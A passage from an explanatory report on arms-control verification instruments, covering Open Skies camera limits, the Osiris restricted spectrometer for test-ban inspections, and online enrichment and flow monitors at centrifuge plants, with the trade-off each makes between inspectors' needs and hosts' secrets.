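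The German aircraft carries colour and near-infrared cameras for use at three heights, and Romania has the eight-camera system that Ciobanu and colleagues describe. Turkey was still using film in 2018 but had started a programme to modernise its cameras. The ministry did not say what the Turkish aircraft would carry in 2026. Germany also installed a thermal infrared camera, which Fiorenza (2021) reported was being calibrated in October 2021. None of the four announcements mentions infrared.

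### What happened to 30 centimetres

The treaty's limit on the sharpness of photographs stayed the same from 1992 onwards, but companies began selling pictures that were about as sharp. A host state then revealed less by admitting an Open Skies camera, and a state with good satellites learned less by flying one. The United States could leave the treaty without losing much intelligence of its own, but its smaller allies had more to lose.

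Better technology also made the limit harder to enforce. Resolutions of 20 and even 10 centimetres became the norm in ordinary aerial surveying, according to Teledyne Imaging, so a standard commercial camera could easily capture finer detail than the limit allowed if its crew flew low enough. The parties kept the limit but had to replace the test for compliance, and their experts worked for more than seven years before the first digital certification.

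The resolution limit also did not cover which wavelengths a camera could record. Near-infrared images can show that the branches covering a vehicle are dead, which a black-and-white photograph with the same resolution may not. The commission defined the permitted wavelengths separately.

The treaty allows thermal cameras a resolution of 50 centimetres, but the designers of the German system expected theirs to reach only 90 to 130 centimetres. According to Spitzer in 2018, commercial thermal satellites could resolve only objects tens of metres across. An inspector could therefore get more new information from a thermal image much coarser than the limit than from the sharpest photograph the treaty allowed. The American budget law of 2018 also restricted money for approving thermal and radar sensors unless the president certified that Russia was fully complying with the treaty.

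## Restricted instruments in test-ban inspections

Inspectors searching for a secret nuclear test would carry instruments limited by software, whereas the Open Skies experts had to stop software from getting more out of a camera than their treaty allowed. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, prohibits all nuclear explosions and lets a member state request an on-site inspection where it suspects one. Nobody has held such an inspection because the treaty is not in force. Forty-four named states must ratify it first, and nine of them have not, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

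The treaty's preparatory organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs most of a planned network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories. Its head, Robert Floyd, told Kommersant journalist Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* that the network is more than 90 percent ready. The stations can record a tremor and estimate its location, but inspectors would have to find out whether a nuclear explosion caused it.

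### What the inspectors look for

Part II of the treaty's Protocol, reprinted in a schedule to Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998), sets the rules. An inspection may cover up to 1,000 square kilometres and last 60 days, with a possible extension of 70 days. The team may have at most 40 members, except during drilling, and none may come from the host or the state that requested the inspection. Because an international body carries out the inspection, the host cannot expect to inspect the same people in return.

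For the first 25 days, the team may take photographs, measure radiation, sample soil, water and air, and listen for aftershocks. If the inspection continues, it may also use ground-penetrating radar, magnetic mapping and small artificial tremors to look for a cavity or a zone of crushed rock. Drilling needs separate approval from the Executive Council, a body of member states.

A nuclear explosion leaves two kinds of radioactive evidence. Fission products are the fragments of split uranium or plutonium atoms, and activation products are ordinary materials that neutrons have made radioactive. If an underground test vents, meaning it leaks to the surface, it may drop fission products on the ground as particles. Even if it doesn't vent, radioactive xenon gas may seep up through cracks in the rock.

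Neutrons from the explosion also turn calcium in the surrounding soil into argon-37, a gas that loses half its radioactivity every 35 days. That is just slow enough for an inspection. Of the argon-37 present when the team starts, about 30 percent would remain after 60 days and 8 percent after 130. *Measurement of 37Ar to support technology for On-site Inspection* (Aalseth, Day and colleagues, 2010) describes a detector that can register the equivalent of one decay every 22 seconds in a cubic metre of air. Argon-37 should also worry a host less than most evidence, because it forms in the soil around the bomb and so reveals little about how the bomb was built.

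### What the host may hide

Under the Protocol's managed access rules, a host may cover sensitive equipment, stores and displays. It may limit radiation measurements to showing whether the types and energies of radiation relevant to the inspection are present, and it may restrict the analysis of samples in the same way. The list of protective measures is open-ended. The host might have only two or three days to prepare, since the team can arrive 24 hours after notification and must be in the inspection area within another 36.

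A host may also close some ground altogether. Each restricted-access site can cover up to 4 square kilometres, and all the sites together can cover up to 50. That total is 5 percent of the largest permitted inspection area, but the limit is the same for smaller areas, so a host could close an eighth of a 400-square-kilometre inspection area.

The team can put instruments at the boundary of a closed site, and no point inside is more than about 1.1 kilometres from the edge. A seismometer at the boundary would miss very little, but a gamma-ray detector would miss nearly everything, because air absorbs half the gamma rays from caesium-137, a common fission product, in about 75 metres.

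Inspectors may not enter buildings for the first 25 days, unless they have to walk through one to enter a mine or cavern. After that, the team leader must tell the host why the team needs to enter a particular building, how many inspectors would go in and what they would do. The host makes the final decision on any access, but it must make "every reasonable effort" to meet the inspection's needs by alternative means. A dispute over one site may not delay work elsewhere.

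The Protocol does not define those alternative means. A host could presumably offer soil from just outside a closed building, or data from its own monitoring stations. But the host judges whether the inspectors' case for entry is convincing, and no on-site arbitrator can overrule it. An inspection team could therefore leave without knowing whether the host had refused entry to protect an unrelated secret or to hide a test site.

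*On-Site Inspections*, the American government's analysis of the Protocol, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, also notes that a host need not reveal where its restricted sites are until the team asks to enter one. If the team never asks, the host never has to show its rivals which places it considers secret.

The host may also supply its own photographer, examine every picture, and keep those that show sensitive places unrelated to the inspection. (Under Open Skies, the inspector kept the pictures and the host got copies.) The inspectors have a right to one set of flights over the area, lasting up to 12 hours in total, with binoculars, video cameras, and hand-held cameras. They can carry gamma-ray or infrared instruments only on extra flights, which need the host's consent.

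The team must analyse samples on site whenever possible, and can send them abroad only after showing that the analysis cannot be done there. This rule is sensible for the host because software can hide part of a measurement, but a foreign laboratory could test a soil sample for anything it contains.

### Equipment at the point of entry

Under the Protocol, a conference of all the treaty's members would approve the equipment at its first session. The conference can't meet until the treaty is in force, so no approved list exists yet, although committees in Vienna have settled some of the technical restrictions. The organisation's staff would keep, calibrate and certify the permanent equipment and attach seals to it.

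When the team lands, the host may check, with the team watching, that each item has been approved and certified. It may exclude an item that lacks either, or that does not fit the inspection mandate, the document that authorises the visit and lists the equipment. According to the American analysis, a host may not exclude an approved item on that list. In missile inspections, by contrast, the escorts could keep out an unlisted item if the team leader's explanation did not convince them.

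The host can still restrict how the team uses the item in the field by invoking managed access. This moves disputes from the airport, where a refusal could end the work before it began, to particular places in the inspection area. According to the American analysis, there is no procedure for settling a disagreement over the inspection plan itself, and the host is expected to offer alternative means.

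This gives a host less assurance than the missile treaties did. Part II of the Protocol gives it no right to buy a copy of an instrument or keep one for private study. The host mainly checks approvals, documents and seals, and would have time for little else. The CTBTO shipped about 150 tonnes of equipment to its 2026 exercise in Namibia, according to Africanews' *La Namibie accueille un exercice international contre les essais nucléaires* (2026). To open a load of that size within 36 hours, a host would have to get through more than four tonnes an hour, with no time left for the drive to the site.

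The host has to rely instead on the neutrality of the international staff who last had the equipment. That may satisfy a small state more easily than a nuclear power that suspects some of the staff sympathize with its rivals.

### Why a full spectrum reveals too much

Particles from a vented test are easiest to identify by their gamma rays. A gamma-ray spectrometer counts the rays it detects at each energy and produces a spectrum, a graph with a peak at each energy where an isotope is emitting. A peak's position identifies the isotope, and its size shows how much of the isotope is present.

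The same graph would also show an inspector other activity at the site. *Osiris Validation & Verification Report* (Caffrey, Krebs and Wharton, 2019) includes a spectrum of fission products with an extra peak at 1,001.0 kiloelectronvolts (keV, the usual unit of gamma-ray energy). The peak comes from protactinium-234m, which forms as uranium-238 decays. Plutonium has peaks too, and their relative sizes can show whether it is weapons-grade. If a state had processed plutonium at the site long ago and tested nothing since, an ordinary spectrometer could still reveal a secret.

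The neutron detectors used in missile inspections avoided this problem by not registering energy. Test-ban inspections can't do the same, because the evidence is in the energies of the gamma rays. A cheaper, cruder gamma-ray detector wouldn't work either, since it would blur neighbouring peaks together. Caffrey, Egger and colleagues (2015), in *On-Site Inspection RadioIsotopic Spectroscopy (Osiris) System Development*, concluded that the spectra of fission products are complicated enough to require a high-purity germanium detector, one of the sharpest types available. The limit therefore has to be applied when the data are processed.

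*Initial Recommendations for Restricting Gamma-Ray Spectrometry Measurements of Radionuclides for On-Site Inspections*, by Kreek, Buckley and Wild, was an early proposal for such a restriction. It started from an American list of seven fission products found in particles, along with four forms of xenon and argon-37. A committee of the preparatory organisation later agreed on 17 isotopes for gamma-ray measurements, keeping the original seven and adding ten, including caesium-134, caesium-137, iodine-131 and iodine-132.

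### How Osiris filters a spectrum

Osiris, an American instrument built around that list, is restricted-functionality equipment, meaning that some functions are disabled or hidden so that its users can read only agreed quantities. Idaho National Laboratory adapted the software from a device that identifies the contents of chemical munitions and could already hide its spectra from the operator.

A germanium detector, on a tripod over the ground or beside a soil sample, sends its readings to a rugged notebook computer. The computer finds the peaks in the spectrum, fits a curve to each one, and looks up which isotope emits at that energy. It applies the filter only after these steps. The operator sees 17 thermometer-style bars, one for each agreed isotope, and can click any bar for details. The display updates every ten seconds.

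The designers also closed some less obvious leaks. Calibrating the instrument requires measuring a known source, and the same spectrum could reveal secret isotopes on the site, so during calibration the screen shows only the peaks expected from the source. The spectrometer's own memory normally survives a loss of power, so Osiris erases it whenever someone unplugs the cable to the computer.

Osiris stores the spectrum itself on the computer's hard disk in encrypted form, with a hash (a short code calculated from the file) that would expose any later change. This would violate the Los Alamos rule for warhead measurements, that nothing sensitive may remain once a device is off. An expert could decrypt the file and check the software's work, which could help settle a dispute. But whoever holds the key can also read everything the filter hid, so the parties would have to agree on who should hold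 it.

### Three peaks within ten kiloelectronvolts

The table lists some isotopes that might turn up in an inspection. The energies come from the Osiris report, and the half-lives are standard values.

| Isotope | Energy of one of its peaks | Half-life | Does Osiris show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tellurium-132 | 228.2 keV | 3.2 days | Yes |
| Caesium-137 | 661.7 keV | 30 years | Yes |
| Iodine-132 | 667.7 keV | 2.3 hours, but tellurium-132 keeps producing it | Yes |
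| Antimony-125 | 671.1 keV | 2.8 years | No |
| Zirconium-95 | 756.7 keV | 64 days | Yes |
| Niobium-95 | 765.8 keV | 35 days | Yes |
| Protactinium-234m | 1,001.0 keV | 1.2 minutes, but uranium-238 keeps producing it | No |

Suppose a host once spilled reactor waste that is now five years old. The iodine-132 decayed away within weeks, because the tellurium-132 that produces it has a half-life of 3.2 days. Caesium-137 and antimony-125 are still in the soil.

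The simplest filter would count all gamma rays in an energy window around each agreed peak. If the window for iodine-132 ran from 664 to 672 keV, it would also include the antimony peak at 671.1 keV. The display would then report iodine-132, which is strong evidence of fission in the past few weeks, and the host would face an accusation over old waste.

Osiris avoids this by fitting the peaks separately. Its detector has fine enough resolution to distinguish the iodine and antimony peaks, which are 3.4 keV apart. The software finds a peak centred on 671.1 keV, identifies it as antimony-125 and leaves it off the screen. The inspector sees a bar for caesium-137 and none for iodine-132, which is correct.

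The computer had to identify the antimony to hide it properly, so the host has to trust the software with the information the host wants to protect.

The agreed isotopes can also help to date an event. Zirconium-95 decays into niobium-95, and an explosion produces almost no niobium-95 directly. If R is the radioactivity of the niobium divided by that of the zirconium, then t days after an explosion

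R = 2.2 × (1 − e^(−0.009t))

A ratio of 0.52 means about 30 days have passed, and 0.92 means about 60. Inspectors could compare the resulting date with the date of the tremor that prompted the inspection, without seeing any isotope outside the list.

### Sources that still confuse the result

Reactors make fission products too. In a reactor that has run for a year or more, zirconium-95 and niobium-95 are about equally radioactive, so by the formula above a fresh leak would look like an explosion 67 days old. Caesium-134 is on the list partly to prevent this mistake. Reactors build it up slowly by adding a neutron to the stable caesium that fission leaves behind, and an explosion is over too quickly to make much. Caffrey, Krebs and Wharton give the ratio of caesium-134 to caesium-137 as essentially zero for a weapon test and 0.50 ± 0.05 for the Chernobyl accident.

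The ratio is less reliable for fuel that spends only a short time in a reactor. Factories that make medical isotopes irradiate uranium for days, not years, so their waste contains fresh fission products with very little caesium-134. Fuel for making weapons-grade plutonium also spends a fairly short time in the reactor, so a leak from a secret plutonium plant would look more like an explosion than the Chernobyl fallout did. A host that had not conducted a test could clear itself by showing where the material came from, but it would have good reason not to if that meant revealing the plant.

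The Protocol lets a host restrict measurements to the "presence or absence" of relevant radiation, whereas Osiris reports amounts. Applying the text literally would make these cases harder. If inspectors got only a yes or no for each isotope, they could no longer use the zirconium and niobium to date an event. A cheat could also scatter a trace of caesium-134 on the debris of a test and pass it off as a reactor leak. When the instrument reports amounts, a cheat imitating Chernobyl would have to spread caesium-134 evenly over the same ground as the caesium-137, with half its radioactivity. Reporting amounts for the 17 agreed isotopes reveals a little more about the host than yes-or-no results would, but the extra disclosure seems well worth it.

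### Does the filter cost the inspector much?

A specialist used to reading spectra can fairly complain that Osiris shows the software's conclusions and leaves the analyst to take the fitting on trust. On an ordinary instrument, the analyst can notice an oddly shaped peak, a drift in calibration, or an unexpected isotope distorting its neighbour. The abstract of a 2014 conference poster, *Evaluation of Gamma-Ray Spectroscopy Software for On-Site Inspection*, had already raised the question of how to impose the limit robustly and reliably.

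The designers partly answered this by displaying three natural background isotopes, such as potassium-40, alongside the 17. If those bars look normal, the detector is probably working, even at a site with no fission products. The designers also tested the software on more than 100 spectra and compared its results with those of experts who had examined the full graphs. In 2015 they reported that Osiris identified the agreed isotopes correctly at least 95 percent of the time.

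That is a good result, but it is less reassuring for 17 isotopes at once. If each answer had an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong, all 17 would be right only about 42 percent of the time. This calculation overstates the problem, because the errors probably cluster in faint peaks and a sensible team would not base a finding on one isotope.

False alarms should be rarer. Osiris reports a peak only if it is at least three times the uncertainty in the background beneath it. With random variation alone, an absent isotope would pass that test about once in 740 tries, and at least one of 17 absent isotopes would pass in roughly 2 percent of measurements. START's neutron test used a factor of four, but checked at most four points on an object.

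A more basic weakness is that none of the test spectra came from a nuclear explosion. Germanium detectors did not exist when the United States and most other countries stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1963, and the developers knew of no sharp spectra from a nuclear test. Two other American laboratories therefore generated 100 spectra by computer. The developers also measured seven uranium samples from a research reactor, but these had cooled for at least six months, long enough for tellurium-132 and iodine-131 to decay away. The evidence for the short-lived isotopes that matter most soon after a test was therefore mostly simulated.

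This evidence doesn't distinguish the loss caused by the filter from the loss caused by automatic analysis. Researchers could measure the filter's effect directly by giving two teams the same spectra, one as the full graph and the other as the 17 bars, and counting how often each team reached the right conclusion about the site.

### Rehearsals in Kazakhstan, Jordan and Namibia

The CTBTO has no real inspections to learn from, so it has to rely on exercises. It held full-scale exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, and a third began in Namibia in late 2026.

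Osiris did not exist at the time of the Kazakhstan exercise. Inspectors used its spectrometer in Jordan, standing it on a tripod to measure the ground. In 2019 Caffrey, Krebs and Wharton, who built it, wrote that it "is said to have performed well", but this is a second-hand report and concerns the spectrometer more than the restriction. The developers began testing the hardware and filter together only in 2016, and finished the encryption software in 2018.

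In July 2024 the CTBTO held a three-week rehearsal in Hungary. Scoop's *High-level Visit Offers Behind The Scenes Look At CTBTO Build-Up Exercise* (2024) reports that 40 stand-in inspectors searched 382 square kilometres, and that the rehearsal involved more than 130 participants from 42 countries and nearly 100 tonnes of equipment. It prepared for a full exercise planned for 2025 but held in 2026.

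The Namibian exercise was due to run until November 20, 2026, according to Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). Floyd told Chernenko that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were taking part, including Russians. An international group wrote the scenario and planted physical evidence in the desert. One team plays the inspectors, another the host state, and others the states that asked for the inspection. Floyd thinks the realism is useful because nobody can foresee everything on paper.

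Exercises in which people play the host matter most for managed access, because its rules depend so heavily on negotiation. No one can tell from the treaty text how long two teams will argue over a locked building, or whether inspectors will accept a soil sample from outside the fence. But people playing a host have no real secrets to lose, so they may give way sooner than a weapons laboratory would.

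The organisers rightly brought no nuclear material to the Namibian desert, but this limits what the exercise can show about restricted spectrometers. An instrument that displays only fission products can detect only faint traces of old fallout there. The teams can practise setting it up, getting the host to accept it and arguing over where it may go, but they can't learn how often it would miss the debris of a real test.

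## Enrichment and flow monitors at centrifuge plants

A test-ban inspection would last a few months, but uranium enrichment plants run for decades, and the IAEA may keep instruments in them for years. An instrument that reveals only a little each day could therefore reveal a lot over time.

Natural uranium contains about 0.71 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors. Power reactors usually need 3 to 5 percent, and weapons need about 90 percent. To raise this percentage, called the enrichment, a plant turns uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spins it at high speed in cylinders called centrifuges. Each centrifuge raises the enrichment only slightly, so operators connect hundreds or thousands of them in a cascade. Feed gas enters the cascade, enriched product leaves through one pipe, and depleted gas, called tails, leaves through another.

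The centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it for bombs. Engineers measure enrichment effort in kilograms or tonnes of separative work. Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016), in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, calculate that under ideal conditions a weapon's worth of material takes about 5 tonnes of separative work from natural uranium, but only 1.2 tonnes from uranium already at 5 percent. Making reactor fuel at 5 percent therefore takes about three quarters of the effort needed to make weapons material from natural uranium.

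### What inspectors need and what operators guard

*On Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) UF6 Tests for 1.5” Sch40 SS Pipe* (March-Leuba, Garner and colleagues, 2016) summarises the model approach for centrifuge plants that the IAEA drew up in 2006. Inspectors have to detect an operator who removes declared uranium, secretly feeds in extra uranium to make more fuel, or enriches beyond the declared maximum. They need to know how much uranium enters and leaves to detect the first two, and they need to measure enrichment to detect the third.

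Operators mainly guard the design of the centrifuge. In the 1970s and 1980s, agents of Pakistan and Iraq stole technology from Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company, for secret weapons programmes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013).

A rival can learn useful things about a centrifuge plant without a blueprint. Baker, Dekker and colleagues (1994) explain in *Developments in Safeguards as Applicable to Urenco's Enrichment Plants* that Urenco's fourth generation of centrifuges had about ten times the capacity of its first because engineers made the rotors longer and faster. Anyone who knows the capacity of a single machine can therefore roughly estimate its length and speed. The pipework shows how the operator has arranged the cascade, and the gas pressure in the pipes gives an idea of the machines' operating conditions.

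### The Hexapartite compromise

Inspectors asked to enter the enrichment plant at Almelo in the Netherlands and were refused, a former IAEA negotiator recalls in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the American national laboratory PNNL. Inspectors could check the outside of the building, but from there they could not rule out diversion or higher enrichment.

In November 1980, six countries with centrifuge technology (Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Australia) set up the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate (Menzel 1984, *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*).

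Urenco's three home countries struggled to agree among themselves. Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, uses government documents to show that by late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared the Dutch would make their own arrangement for Almelo. Walker concludes that the partnership slowed the talks but probably led to a better result, since shared control of the technology also helps stop it from spreading.

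On February 4, 1983, the project settled on the IAEA's rule of infrequent, unannounced visits to the cascade halls, with most inspection work done outside them. During these visits, inspectors would use an instrument to check that the product was enriched to less than 20 percent, the boundary between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* calls this a "go/no-go" technique and notes that the approach was to apply equally to every country with centrifuge technology.

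According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors came to Urenco every month to check the accounts, the seals on containers and some video surveillance, and once a year they verified the whole inventory. In the cascade halls they compared the pipework with drawings and photographs to make sure nobody had altered it. Inspectors could not take the photographs away, so these stayed at the plant under the inspectors' seal, which kept the operator from tampering with them.

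The 20 percent threshold protected operators well because the result did not reveal the exact enrichment, but a plant that had declared 4 percent could make 19 percent uranium and still pass. By the standard formula, making 19 percent uranium takes nearly nine tenths of the separative work needed for weapons-grade material. Inspectors had to check the product cylinders to detect the higher enrichment.

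### Yes-or-no monitors on product pipes

Uranium-235 emits gamma rays at 186 keV, and many of them pass through the wall of a pipe. A detector clamped to the outside can measure the uranium-235 inside by counting them. The count alone doesn't give the enrichment, because a dense gas at 4 percent can emit as many gamma rays as a thin gas at 20 percent. The inspector also has to measure the total amount of gas and divide the amount of uranium-235 by it.

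This was difficult because the gas was so thin. Strittmatter (1982), in *A Gas-Phase UF6 Enrichment Monitor*, achieved a precision of 0.74 percent in 1,000 seconds of counting, but on gas at 700 torr, close to atmospheric pressure. The gas in Urenco's product pipes was hundreds of times thinner. Uranium deposits on the walls of some of the older pipes also emitted the same gamma rays as the gas.

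British and American teams built instruments that could tell whether the uranium gas in a plant's pipes was enriched above or below 20 percent. Packer, in *Measurement of the Enrichment of Uranium in the Pipework*, expected a measurement to take about 30 minutes, including setup. Inspectors in Britain and Japan used one of these instruments, the Cascade Header Enrichment Monitor, for many years. It needed liquid nitrogen, and the British one became unreliable and went out of use in 2008, according to Friend, in *URENCO Conference on GCEP Safeguards, held in December 2009*.

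The British then developed the Continuous Enrichment Monitor (CEMO), which stayed on the pipe permanently. Its gamma-ray detector looked at the gas from one side, and a small cadmium-109 source sent 22 keV X-rays through it. The more gas there was in the pipe, the fewer X-rays got through, which gave the pressure. The monitor calculated the enrichment E from

E = K × γ ÷ p

where γ is the rate of 186 keV gamma rays, p is the pressure and K is a constant for that pipe. It then added three times the statistical uncertainty, and counted production as confirmed only if the higher figure was still in the low-enriched range. For a product of about 4 percent, a reading would have to be about five times too high to cause a false alarm.

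Eight CEMO detectors began monitoring eight cascades at Capenhurst in England in July 1992. Baker and colleagues, who worked for Urenco, report that the measurements were very accurate and that the monitor reliably detected when gas stopped flowing. On the eighth cascade, deposits on the pipe absorbed more than twice as many X-rays as the gas did. Counting the deposits as gas would have overstated the pressure at least threefold, so the operators had to adjust the calibration. In a two-day test at Almelo, the readings varied about as much as expected from random counting. The results are good, but Baker and colleagues give no long-run false alarm rate.

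CEMO was meant to answer a yes-or-no question, but its control unit displayed and stored the uranium-235 content, pressure and enrichment for each pipe. Inspectors could see when each cascade stopped and for how long. The location of the equipment protected the operator more than the yes-or-no rule did. The detectors sat outside the restricted hall and the control unit was in a cabinet under the inspectors' seal, so neither gave anyone a view of the centrifuges.

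By 2009 CEMO was running on 22 pipes in Britain. Many delegates at Urenco's safeguards conference in Chester that year considered it too expensive, and inspectors found its old software difficult to use.

### How the Online Enrichment Monitor works

The IAEA's replacement, the Online Enrichment Monitor (OLEM), measures the gas at a different point: the unit header, the pipe that collects the product from a group of cascades called a unit. Pumps compress the gas on its way into the header, raising its pressure from a few torr to about 40, which makes the gamma-ray signal much stronger. March-Leuba and colleagues also mention that operators are less concerned about inspectors measuring pressure there, because it is not the pressure inside the cascades.

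OLEM takes the pressure from a gauge and the temperature from sensors on the outside of the pipe, and uses them to calculate the density of the gas. It therefore needs no radioactive source, as Lebrun, Moeslinger and colleagues (2016), in *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)*, point out. The enrichment in percent is

E = K × C ÷ D

where C is the number of gamma rays counted per second, after removing the background, and D is the density of the gas in kilograms per cubic metre.

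March-Leuba and colleagues tested the monitor in August 2014 on a loop of pipe at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. With one way of counting the gamma rays, K came to 0.295. They filled the loop with gas at 4.62 percent enrichment and a pressure of 45.6 torr. At 25 degrees, uranium hexafluoride at that pressure has a density of 0.863 kilograms per cubic metre. The detector counted 13.84 gamma rays a second above the background, so

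E = 0.295 × 13.84 ÷ 0.863 = 4.73 percent

This is close to the true value, but the team had used the 4.62 percent gas to find K, so gas at another enrichment gives a fairer test. For the 6.0 percent gas at 57 torr, the same calculation gives about 5.7 percent, an error of roughly 6 percent of the true value. Other ways of counting did better on that gas and worse on some of the other gases. The pressure readings were uncertain by about 1 torr, which explains part of the error.

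Random counting error matters less. With a background of about 11.8 counts a second, a ten-minute measurement of the 4.62 percent gas has a statistical uncertainty of about 1.5 percent of its value, and an hour of data reduces this to about 0.6 percent.

The monitor can determine the background from its own readings because the pressure in a unit header changes, for instance when staff attach or remove a cylinder. Gamma rays from the gas increase with its density, while those from deposits and the room stay the same. Plotting the readings against density gives a straight line whose value at zero density is the background and whose slope gives the enrichment. If an operator held the pressure constant, the deposits' gamma rays would be harder to separate from those of the gas.

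Inspectors who measure a whole unit cannot see how individual cascades perform. Suppose nine cascades produce 4.5 percent uranium, a tenth produces 20 percent, and all ten send the same amount into the header. The mixture is 6.05 percent. A monitor that only checked for 20 percent would miss this. OLEM would probably detect the change within an hour, but it could not identify which cascade caused it. Because OLEM gives a number instead of a yes or no, it recovers much of the information inspectors lost by moving away from the cascades.

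### What flow and weight add

Inspectors can't tell from enrichment readings whether uranium is missing. They need to know how much gas goes through the plant, and that brings them closer to learning how well the centrifuges perform. Liu, Lv and Ying (2016), in *Continuous measuring the enrichment of the tails in GCEPs*, note that for a plant using natural uranium, the product flow and the enrichments of the product and tails are enough to work out its separative capacity.

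Goldston and colleagues describe a reference plant whose figures show how. Each of its eight units has ten cascades of 1,000 centrifuges, and turns natural uranium into product at 5.05 percent and tails at 0.29 percent. Suppose a flow meter shows that a unit makes P = 184 kilograms of product a day. The uranium-235 going in has to equal the uranium-235 coming out, so the unit needs about F = 2,085 kilograms of feed and leaves T = 1,901 kilograms of tails. The standard formula for separative work is

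separative work = P × V(product) + T × V(tails) − F × V(feed)

where V(x) = (1 − 2x) × ln((1 − x) ÷ x). The result is about 1,370 kilograms of separative work a day, or 500 tonnes a year. An inspector who knew that the hall held 10,000 machines could divide by that number and get 50 kilograms a year for each centrifuge, which is close to what the operator wants to keep secret.

The IAEA already gets much of this information from the plant's accounts, which record the weight and enrichment of the cylinders going in and out. A flow meter would mainly add timing. After a restart, a cascade takes hours to settle, and how long depends partly on how much gas each centrifuge holds. Averaging the flow readings over ten minutes does little to hide that settling time.

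| Reading | What it gives the inspector | What it could disclose | What limits the disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 186 keV gamma rays | Uranium-235 in the pipe | Little without the gas density | The detector looks only at a short length of pipe |
| Pressure | Density of the gas | Operating conditions, if measured beside the cascades | OLEM measures after the pumps |
| Enrichment of product and tails | Whether the plant keeps to its declaration | Separative capacity, once combined with flow | OLEM gives one figure for several cascades |
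| Flow or cylinder weight | How much uranium passes through | Capacity, and behaviour after a restart | Operators can supply weights and no flow data |

Engineers have several ways to measure flow. Goldston and colleagues mention a narrow section in the pipe with a pressure gauge on each side. This is simple but requires cutting into the operator's pipe. Another method is to split some of the uranium with pulses of neutrons and time the fragments' arrival downstream, which leaves the pipe intact but is complicated. *Fissile Flow and Enrichment Monitor for GCEP Advanced Safeguards Application* (2010) describes estimating the flow from a pump's speed and electricity use. This method worked in a low-pressure loop at Oak Ridge.

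Load cells, the scales under the feed, product and tails cylinders, are a less intrusive option. Operators already use them to run the plant. A unit like the one above would empty a standard feed cylinder about every four days. If the load cells showed more cylinders being emptied than the operator had declared, someone would be feeding in undeclared uranium. Smith and Lebrun (2011), in *Design, modeling and viability analysis of an online uranium Enrichment Monitor*, propose combining the weights with OLEM's readings over time to find the mass of uranium-235 in each cylinder.

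The main weakness of load cells is that the operator owns them. Goldston and colleagues consider them crucial for detecting misuse but not fully independent, and recommend adding flow meters, under the IAEA's own seal, beside the OLEM detectors. Unattended stations that weigh finished cylinders would provide another check. The stations would also count neutrons, which come mostly from uranium-234, an isotope whose share rises with that of uranium-235.

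Even good flow data would leave some uranium unaccounted for. The unit above puts about 9.3 kilograms of uranium-235 into its product each day. If OLEM consistently read 2 percent too low, the error over a year would be about 68 kilograms, close to the 75 kilograms that the IAEA treats as a significant quantity in low-enriched uranium. Laboratory analysis is more precise, so inspectors still need samples for the accounts.

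### What operators object to

Urenco's Chester conference brought together 77 people from 13 countries, including plant operators, inspectors and government officials. According to Friend's summary, most delegates considered flow meters unnecessary or too intrusive, or thought load cells would do the job more easily. Delegates were more divided over detailed monitoring of the enrichment process, which some feared would spread centrifuge secrets to competitors or to states that wanted weapons.

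Delegates also disagreed about sending data off-site. Automatic transmission to the IAEA in Vienna could save inspectors many trips, but people unknown to the host government might see the data. Employees of the enrichment companies and of Euratom needed security clearance, but IAEA staff did not. As with Osiris, encryption does not resolve this objection, because the people who hold the key can still read the data.

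As early as 1994, Baker and colleagues warned that a false alarm would create a lot of work for everyone and raise unfounded suspicion about the plant. Continuous monitoring makes false alarms harder to avoid because it takes so many readings. Goldston and colleagues' reference plant would need 24 OLEM detectors, which would make about 1.26 million ten-minute readings a year. At the 1 percent false alarm rate that the IAEA often accepts for single measurements, that would be about 35 false alarms a day. Even a threshold of three times the statistical uncertainty would give about 1,700 a year. Requiring two high readings in a row would cut this to two or three a year if the errors were independent.

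Equipment faults are rarely independent. *Field Trial of LANL On-Line Advanced Enrichment Monitor for UF6 GCEP* describes a trial at Capenhurst in which a Los Alamos monitor was normally accurate to within 1 percent, but its readings sometimes jumped by about 2 percent, possibly because of clock errors. A faulty clock can shift many readings in the same direction, so repeating the measurement does not remove the error.

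Inspectors want finer data because a large plant could make weapons material quickly. In Goldston and colleagues' scenario, an operator re-pipes one of the eight units and feeds it with product from the other seven. The plant could make enough material for about 12 weapons a month, or 17 if it started with ten days of stored product. The new pipes would bypass the unit header, so OLEM would not detect the highly enriched gas. Load cells or flow meters would show that the unit had stopped, but the operator could blame maintenance.

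Goldston and colleagues suggest putting seals on the sampling ports that an operator might use to connect new pipes, and installing sensors for hydrogen fluoride, a gas that forms when uranium hexafluoride leaks into moist air. A hydrogen fluoride sensor would work well as a capability-limited sensor because inspectors could use it to detect that someone had opened a pipe, but would learn almost nothing about the centrifuges.

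Some of the Chester delegates thought such measures should be limited, because a state under too much scrutiny would build a secret plant. The argument has some merit, but a secret plant with a capacity of 5 tonnes of separative work a year would take a year to produce what Goldston and colleagues' re-piped unit could produce in a few days. Other delegates complained that about three quarters of the world's enrichment capacity was outside the inspection system, mostly in states with nuclear weapons. That is unfair to the operators under inspection, but it does not show that the monitors reveal too much.

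### Natanz

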